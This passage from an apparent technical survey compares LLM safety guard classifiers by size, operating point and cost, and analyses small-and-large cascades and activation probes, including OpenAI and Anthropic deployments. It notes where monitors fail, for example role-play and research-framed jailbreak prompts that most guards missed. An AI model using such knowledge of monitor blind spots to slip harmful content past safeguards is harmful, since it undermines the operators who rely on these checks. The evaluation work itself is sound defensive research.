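Some evaluators have found that larger guards do worse. Young tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on the same 1,445 prompts, and the smaller model was more accurate in both families. Young suggests that safety classification may not benefit from larger models as other language tasks do, and advises operators to consider smaller ones. The last column of the table below gives balanced accuracy.

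| Guard | Accuracy | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 59.6% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 69.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 64.1% |

The two Llama Guard models make very different kinds of error. The 8B model misses nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts but passes almost all the harmless ones. The 1B model catches far more harm, but it fails to pass more than a third of the harmless prompts. (Its false positive rate may be somewhat below 35.9%, because Young's accuracy figures appear to count unreadable outputs as errors.)

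The 1B model is more accurate on Young's prompts because 65% of them are harmful. If both models kept the same error rates, the 8B model would be more accurate on any traffic with less than 48% harmful prompts. If 7% of prompts were harmful, the 8B model would be 92% accurate and the 1B model 64%. The 8B model would still miss most harmful prompts, so its higher accuracy would not make it a good guard.

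The two models have different operating points (combinations of recall and false positive rate), so a fair comparison would require adjusting one model to match the other's false positive rate. Young's figures allow only a rough version of this. Suppose an operator used the 8B model and also flagged a random 34% of the prompts the model passed. Together, these steps would flag 35.9% of the harmless prompts, the same as the 1B model, but only 48% of the harmful ones, compared with the 1B model's 58%.

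In the other direction, if the operator randomly ignored most of the 1B model's flags, so that only 2.7% of the harmless prompts stayed flagged, the model would catch about 4% of the harmful ones, compared with 22% for the 8B model. Each model beats a randomly adjusted version of the other. Changing a threshold should work better than random adjustment, but Young's figures do not show how much better, so they are not enough to determine which model separates harmful from harmless prompts more accurately.

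The result may also depend on how well the test matches the policy the guards were trained on. About three-quarters of Young's harmful prompts come from two collections of jailbreaks, and the prompts that most guards missed were mainly role-play scenarios and requests framed as research. A guard trained to look for harmful subject matter may pass a role-play prompt that asks for nothing clearly harmful. In Meta's own English test, which uses the categories both models were trained on, the 8B model had a higher F1 than the 1B model and fewer than half as many false positives.

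ShieldGemma is better evidence for Young's claim, because its two sizes have similar false positive rates. The 2B model wrongly flagged 29 of the 510 harmless prompts and the 9B model 21, but the 2B model caught about 119 more of the 935 harmful ones. If an operator randomly ignored enough of the 2B model's flags to match the 9B model's false positive rate, the 2B model would still catch about as many harmful prompts as the 9B model.

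However, the 2B model's accuracy varied by 20.7 points across Young's seven templates, far more than the 7.7-point gap between the two sizes. Young did not run the 9B model in the template test, so a different template might change which size is more accurate.

The 9B ShieldGemma was 8.7 points less accurate than the 2B model on the public prompts and 2.1 points more accurate on the new ones, although the second difference amounts to only three prompts. This doesn't fit one of Young's explanations, that larger models memorise public benchmarks and generalise less well, because the larger model would then do better on the public prompts and worse on the new ones.

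Comparisons across families are even weaker evidence about size, because the guards also differ in policy and training data. Harsh and colleagues conclude that "larger is not safer" from 14 such guards. The correlation between size and recall was 0.21, but with so few guards the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so larger guards could still have considerably higher recall. They also suggest that the larger guards may have been trained to avoid false positives, which would be a difference in operating point.

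### How one setting can reverse the order

The ranking of model sizes within a single family can change with the operating point, as it does for Qwen3Guard. The table gives its F1 scores in loose and strict mode from Alibaba-AAIG's tests.

| Test | Loose: 0.6B | Loose: 4B | Loose: 8B | Strict: 0.6B | Strict: 4B | Strict: 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 82.2 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 |
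| Safe-completion prompts | 48.2 | 38.9 | 38.0 | 72.8 | 80.8 | 79.9 |
| Safe-completion replies | 43.0 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 59.7 | 66.5 | 66.3 |

The 0.6B model scores highest on all three tests in loose mode, where scores fall as the models get larger, but lowest on all three in strict mode. Whether smaller guards appear to detect attacks better can therefore depend on which mode an evaluator uses.

The likely reason is that the 0.6B model flags more borderline prompts than the larger models do in loose mode. Its low OR-Bench score fits this explanation. But in loose mode it also misses eight of the 100 plainly harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, while the 8B model misses five, so it is not stricter on every kind of prompt.

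Training can shift the operating point too. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, the resulting model passed some borderline items that it would otherwise have flagged. Two sizes in a family come from separate training runs, possibly on different data, so a difference in recall may come from the training mix rather than the number of parameters.

An evaluator could separate these effects as follows:

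- Give both sizes the same template and policy. If the guards learned their policy in training, use labels that follow it.
- Run both on a large set of harmless prompts, and set a separate threshold for each so that both flag the same share, such as 2%.
- Compare recall at those thresholds on a different set of prompts.

The set of harmless prompts has to be large to measure the false positive rate precisely. With Young's 510 harmless prompts, a measured rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. Using 5,000 prompts would reduce the margin to about 0.4 points.

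The evaluator could also plot each model's recall against its false positive rate at every threshold. If one model's curve is higher throughout, that model is better at any false positive rate. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how many false positives the operator can accept.

Lee and colleagues' HarmAug results come close to such a test because they include the area under the precision-recall curve. By that measure, the small student ranked harmful content about as well as its 8B teacher on three of the four datasets and much better on the fourth, ToxicChat. But the student is an encoder trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

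### Accuracy lost for each reduction in size

The table below shows how accuracy changes when a smaller guard replaces a larger one from the same family. Negative numbers are losses, in points of F1 unless the table names another measure. The YuFeng-XGuard figures come from Alibaba-AAIG, and those for Qwen3Guard (in best mode) and ShieldGemma (27B and 9B) come from the Qwen team. The accuracy columns show only selected results, so a blank there does not mean the pair is untested. A blank in the last column means none of the evaluations discussed here timed both sizes under the same conditions.

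| Family and sizes | Size ratio | General prompts | General replies | RTP-LX prompts | Other tests | Measured latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B → 0.6B | 13 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −5.5 | −2.7 on attack replies; −2.8 on safe-completion prompts | |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B → 4B | 2 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −3.4 | −0.5 on Chinese prompts; +0.2 on Chinese replies | |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B → 0.6B | 13 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −10.2 | −4.3 on Chinese prompts; −2.2 on Chinese replies | |
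| ShieldGemma, 27B → 9B | 3 | +0.4 | −3.7 | −6.0 | −2.7 on Chinese prompts; −4.0 on Chinese replies | |
| ShieldGemma, 9B → 2B | 4.5 | | | | +7.7 accuracy (Young) | |
| ShieldGemma, 27B → 2B | 13.5 | | | | | 45 → 33 ms (Wen and colleagues) |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B → 1B | 8 | | | | −4.0 in English (Meta); −18.2 on six English sets (Deng and colleagues); +11.5 accuracy (Young) | |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B → 20B | 6 | | | | −2.7, right under every policy (OpenAI) | |

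## Running a small and a large model together

In a cascade, a small guard checks every message and passes only some of them to a large guard, so the operator pays for the large guard only on those messages. The cascade's accuracy depends on which messages the small guard passes on.

### What a cascade costs

The average cost of checking a message is

c = c_small + p × c_large

where p is the share of messages passed on. If the small guard costs 1 unit per message and the large one costs 13 (roughly the size ratio between the 0.6B and 8B guards compared earlier), passing on 10% gives an average of 1 + 0.1 × 13 = 2.3 units instead of 13.

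With these figures, the cascade has a lower average inference cost than the large guard alone as long as p is below 1 − 1/13, or about 92%. Its inference cost is never lower than the small guard's. Delay also varies around the average, because a message that goes through both guards takes 14 units of time.

The share of messages passed to the large model, p, depends on the traffic. Suppose the small guard passes on whatever it flags, and it flags 90% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of traffic is harmful, p is about 6% and the average cost is 1.8 units. On a test set that is half harmful, p is 47.5% and the average cost is 7.2 units. Measuring a cascade on a balanced public test set therefore greatly overstates its cost in ordinary use.

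### When the large guard sees only flagged messages

If the small guard passes on only what it flags, the cascade blocks a message only when both guards flag it. This limits both kinds of verdict:

cascade recall ≤ the lower of the two guards' recalls

cascade false positive rate ≤ the lower of the two guards' false positive rates

If the small guard has 80% recall, the cascade's recall can't exceed 80%, even if the large guard is perfect. The cascade removes false positives, but it misses everything that either guard would miss.

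Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe an early example from IBM in *When in Doubt, Cascade*. Their detector for social bias, an encoder with 110 million parameters, often flagged text that only mentions a prejudice, such as a sentence explaining why a stereotype is wrong. They used a language model to write more than 300,000 biased and unbiased statements, then trained a second encoder of the same size on these to distinguish endorsing a prejudice from mentioning it. In the cascade, the second encoder checks only the text that the first one flags.

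They tested the detectors on 10,396 statements, half of them hate speech and half replies arguing against it.

| Detector | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 82.4% | 5.0% | 43.7% |
| New encoder | 36.6% | 4.1% | 20.4% |
| Cascade of the two | 32.7% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard (7B) | 9.3% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

The cascade misses more hate speech than either encoder does alone, as expected from the limit on recall. If the two encoders' misses were independent, the cascade would miss 8.9%.

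Nearly all of the cascade's improvement over the original encoder, which Nagireddy and colleagues emphasise, comes from the new encoder. The new encoder alone has about the same average error as the cascade. (The paper gives this average as 19.8% for the cascade, but the cascade's two error rates average 20.5%.) Using the new encoder alone would also take less computation, because the two encoders are the same size and a cascade of two equally large models always takes more computation than one of them. The original encoder flagged 89% of these statements, so the cascade needed almost twice the computation of a single encoder.

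An operator can raise the limit on recall by lowering the score at which the small guard sends a message to the large one. A false positive at this stage uses some extra computation but does not block a user, so the small guard can flag far more messages than it could if its decision were final.

### Passing on uncertain messages

Another option is to let the small guard decide when its score is clearly high or low, and send only the messages with intermediate scores to the large guard. The large guard can then correct both misses and false positives, but only among the messages it receives.

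Suppose a small guard misses 20 of 100 harmful messages at a threshold of 0.5, and passes on everything with a score between 0.1 and 0.9. If 8 of the 20 misses score above 0.1, the large guard could raise recall from 80% to at most 88%. If the small guard is overconfident and only 2 of them score above 0.1, the limit is 82%. (These numbers are invented.)

The method therefore needs calibrated scores, but the calibration studies described earlier found that most guards were overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard called LLaDA-Guard, measures wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, the errors that matter most here. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards in the comparison but made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard. A guard that works well on its own can therefore be a poor choice for deciding what to pass to the larger model.

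The position of the uncertain range also matters. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests a pipeline that sends a message to a later stage if its score falls within a set margin of the threshold. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 barely changed F1 on most datasets. But on toxic text, the best threshold for F1 was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 would extend to a score of zero and include clearly harmless messages. The pipeline sent most of that dataset to its final stage, and average latency rose from 58.6 to 74.5 ms.

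*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) calibrates the small model on validation data, then uses its confidence to decide which prompts to pass to the large model. It also sets explicit limits on latency and false positives, so the operator takes both into account when choosing the range of confidence scores for which prompts are passed on.

### Predicting when the large guard will help

A small guard's uncertainty shows that it may be wrong, but not whether the large guard would do better. If both guards would misclassify a message in a rare language, sending it to the large guard wastes computation.

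In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to predict which messages need the large guard. They ran the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 on the training portion of WildGuardMix and labeled an example "hard" if only the 8B guard got it right, and "easy" otherwise. Hard examples were rare, so they added seven paraphrases of each example. The router is a small network that takes the 1B guard's last hidden state as input. The guard has already computed this state, so the router adds little delay.

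Routing items between a small and a large guard could in principle raise F1 substantially. On the WildGuardMix test set, the 1B guard has an F1 of 67.0 and the 8B guard 70.5. A perfect router would reach 81.0 while using the 8B guard's verdict on only 5.1% of the items (about 86 of 1,689). It would beat the 8B guard because the 1B guard is sometimes right where the 8B guard is wrong. But a perfect router would need the correct labels, so 81.0 is an upper limit.

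The table shows how well the router and four simpler rules identified the messages that need the large guard. The scores are F1 in percent for that class, averaged over six test sets. The simpler rules send a message to the large guard when the small guard's uncertainty exceeds a fixed level, with or without a correction for calibration.

| Rule | Large guard: Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Large guard: Granite Guardian 3 (8B) |
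|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, uncorrected | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| With temperature scaling | 16.6 | 19.8 |
| With contextual calibration | 29.5 | 32.1 |
| With batch calibration | 20.2 | 24.2 |
| Trained router | 49.6 | 52.7 |

A score near 50 is still modest. A router would get exactly 50 if it sent half of the hard items to the large model and half of the items it sent were hard.

The uncertainty rule sends a message to the large guard when the small guard's probability of harm is between about 11% and 89%. Calibrating the small guard with temperature scaling makes the rule perform worse. Temperature scaling keeps the messages in the same order of uncertainty and can only change how many fall inside the range, so the lower score must come from sending too many easy messages to the large guard. Adjusting the range after calibration would have been a fairer test, and leaving it fixed probably explains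 part of the router's lead.

Lee and colleagues report that, with the 8B Llama Guard, the router brought F1 close to the large guard's and added less latency than any of the uncertainty rules. With Granite Guardian, some uncertainty rules raised F1 slightly more than the router did on two of the six sets, but with higher latency.

The router learns about the large guard only from the training labels. Adding the large guard's hidden state as an input improved the router's predictions but made the system slower than running the large guard on everything. An operator who replaces either guard would also have to label the examples again and retrain the router.

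### How OpenAI chooses what to review

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage cascade for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small classifiers with high recall first detect whether a message is about the subject. Safety Reasoner, the company's internal reasoning guard, then checks the messages they flag against a detailed policy. Because the classifiers detect only the subject, OpenAI can change the policy without retraining them.

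OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the accuracy of the biology safeguards, which cover all traffic to the GPT-5 reasoning model. The topic classifier found 96% of the biology conversations, and 74% of the conversations it passed on were about biology. On a test set of difficult cases, the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the content it was meant to catch, with 65% precision.

If both recalls applied to the same messages and the errors were independent, the two stages together would catch about 80%. The real figure could be higher because requests for help with a weapon may be easier to recognise as biology than the average conversation, and ordinary traffic is easier than the monitor's test set.

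Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI therefore sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user sees the reply while the check is still running. This removes the delay, but the user may read harmful text before the system intervenes. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can be more accurate than its reasoning guards, so passing a message to a larger model does not guarantee a better verdict.

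### Anthropic's two cascades

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much compute cascades use in a commercial product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows how much compute each system uses relative to the oldest design and the share of real queries it refused.

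| System | Relative compute | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the two-stage cascade, the small classifier costs a third as much as the large one and passes about 10% of traffic to it. The formula gives an average cost of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large classifier's cost. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that average, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on fewer messages would save little in this system, because most of the cost comes from running the small classifier on every message.

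The cascade accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. A newer, more efficient large classifier produced a threefold reduction by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The formula predicts 2.3, and rounding in the published figures may explain some of the difference.

The last system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations (internal states) the main model already computes while writing a reply. For a main model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4B classifier. The first stage therefore adds almost no compute. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, so the formula gives 0.055 of the large classifier's compute, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43. The measured reduction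 is also about eightfold.

When the probe passes a message on, the system bases its verdict on 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's. This works better than using the classifier alone because the two tend to make different errors. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block messages by itself.

The refusal figures are harder to compare than the cost figures. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's original system. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the final system would have refused during a month of real traffic. In their own comparison, the oldest design refused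 0.073%, so the improvement is much smaller than the contrast with 0.38% suggests. The final system also refuses about 40% more queries than the two-stage cascade. None of these figures measures how many of the refused queries were harmless.

According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the main model, compared with 23.7% for the original system. This is consistent with the relative figure of 3.5%, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

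### Other classifiers that reuse activations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also uses a probe for the small stage, but calls a language model only when the probe is uncertain. Its cascades used the language model less than 10% of the time and still missed less harmful content than the language model did alone. This is possible because the probe's confident verdicts are final, including some that catch harmful prompts the language model would have missed. A cascade that passes on only flagged messages can never catch more than the large model. A version with Gemini 2.5 Flash also made better predictions than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the inference cost.

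Probes can also work without a large guard model. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier called SIREN. They trained a simple probe on each layer of a general-purpose model and kept the internal units that best predicted harm. They then used a small network to combine those units, giving more weight to the layers whose probes had performed best.

They compared SIREN with guards fine-tuned from the same underlying models. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over seven test sets.

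| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard built on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

SIREN had the advantage of training on data from all seven sets. Its lead over Qwen3Guard also depends heavily on the OpenAI Moderation set. Without it, the lead falls from 3.9 to 2.0 points for the 0.6B model and from 3.3 to 1.7 for the 4B model. The Think set is better evidence because SIREN did not train on it. On that set, Jiao and colleagues report that SIREN leads the 8B guard by an average of 11.2% in F1.

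SIREN has about 250 times fewer trainable parameters than a guard model, but the underlying model must still process the text. SIREN can therefore reduce compute by a similar factor only if the operator is already running that model to answer users. Operators who use the main model through a hosted service usually cannot access the activations SIREN needs.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes with 12.6 million parameters reach F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on Aegis 2.0. The probes read only the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper does not test them on other models.

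Operators often replace their main models. A probe's weights refer to particular units in a particular model, and an update can change what those units represent. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* examines this by training each probe on 4,000 prompts and then keeping its weights, layer and threshold fixed when the main model changes. A separate guard reads only text, so an operator can keep it through an update, although the new model's replies may differ from those the guard was trained on.

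### A worked choice between small, large and both

The cheapest arrangement depends on what errors cost as well as on computing costs. Hu's formula for expected cost, given earlier, can include both:

cost per message = t × k + π × miss rate × M + (1 − π) × false positive rate × B

Here t is the computing time in seconds, k the price of a second, π the base rate, M the cost of a miss and B the cost of a wrongful block. In this example, a miss costs $1, a wrongful block costs 1 cent, and a GPU costs $3 an hour. The times are those estimated earlier for single requests with a 500-token input, and the error rates are invented:

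- The small guard is a 0.6B model that gives its verdict in one token (1.5 ms). Used alone, it blocks 80% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones.
- The large guard is an 8B model that writes 300 tokens of reasoning (1.62 seconds). It blocks 92% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones.
- In the cascade, the small guard uses a lower threshold and passes on 95% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. If the two guards' misses are independent, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4% of harmful messages. It wrongly blocks 0.8% of harmless ones, because some of the large guard's false positives never reach it.

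The table shows the cost per million messages at two base rates.

| Base rate and arrangement | Compute | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, small only | $1 | $2,000 | $99 | $2,100 |
| 1%, cascade | $148 | $1,260 | $79 | **$1,487** |
| 1%, large only | $1,350 | $800 | $99 | $2,249 |
| 7%, small only | $1 | $14,000 | $93 | $14,094 |
| 7%, cascade | $217 | $8,820 | $74 | $9,111 |
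| 7%, large only | $1,350 | $5,600 | $93 | **$7,043** |

When 1% of messages are harmful, running the large guard on every message adds more in computing costs than it saves by preventing misses, so the cascade is cheapest. At 7%, the savings from prevented misses cover the extra computing.

Setting the totals equal gives the base rates at which the best option changes. The small guard alone has the lowest total below 0.16%, the cascade between 0.16% and 2.6%, and the large guard above 2.6%. The next table shows how these thresholds shift when one assumption changes.

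| Change | Small only is cheapest | Cascade is cheapest | Large only is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.16% | 0.16% to 2.6% | above 2.6% |
| Both kinds of error cost ten times as much | never | below 0.31% | above 0.31% |
| The large guard runs in batches of 32, at $69 per million messages | never | below 0.18% | above 0.18% |
| Each second that a user waits costs 1 cent | below 2.9% | 2.9% to 26% | above 26% |
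| The small guard passes on 99% of harmful and 20% of harmless messages | below 0.23% | 0.23% to 11% | above 11% |

The large guard is the better choice when computing is cheap or errors are expensive. An operator who can batch requests and whose users do not mind waiting has little reason to build a cascade for traffic with more than a few harmful messages per thousand. In a live chat, where delays annoy users, the cascade is the cheapest choice for a much wider range of traffic.

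In the last row, the small guard passes more messages to the large one, including about twice as many harmless ones. This adds roughly $135 per million messages, but the cascade now catches 91% of harmful messages, almost as many as the large guard alone.
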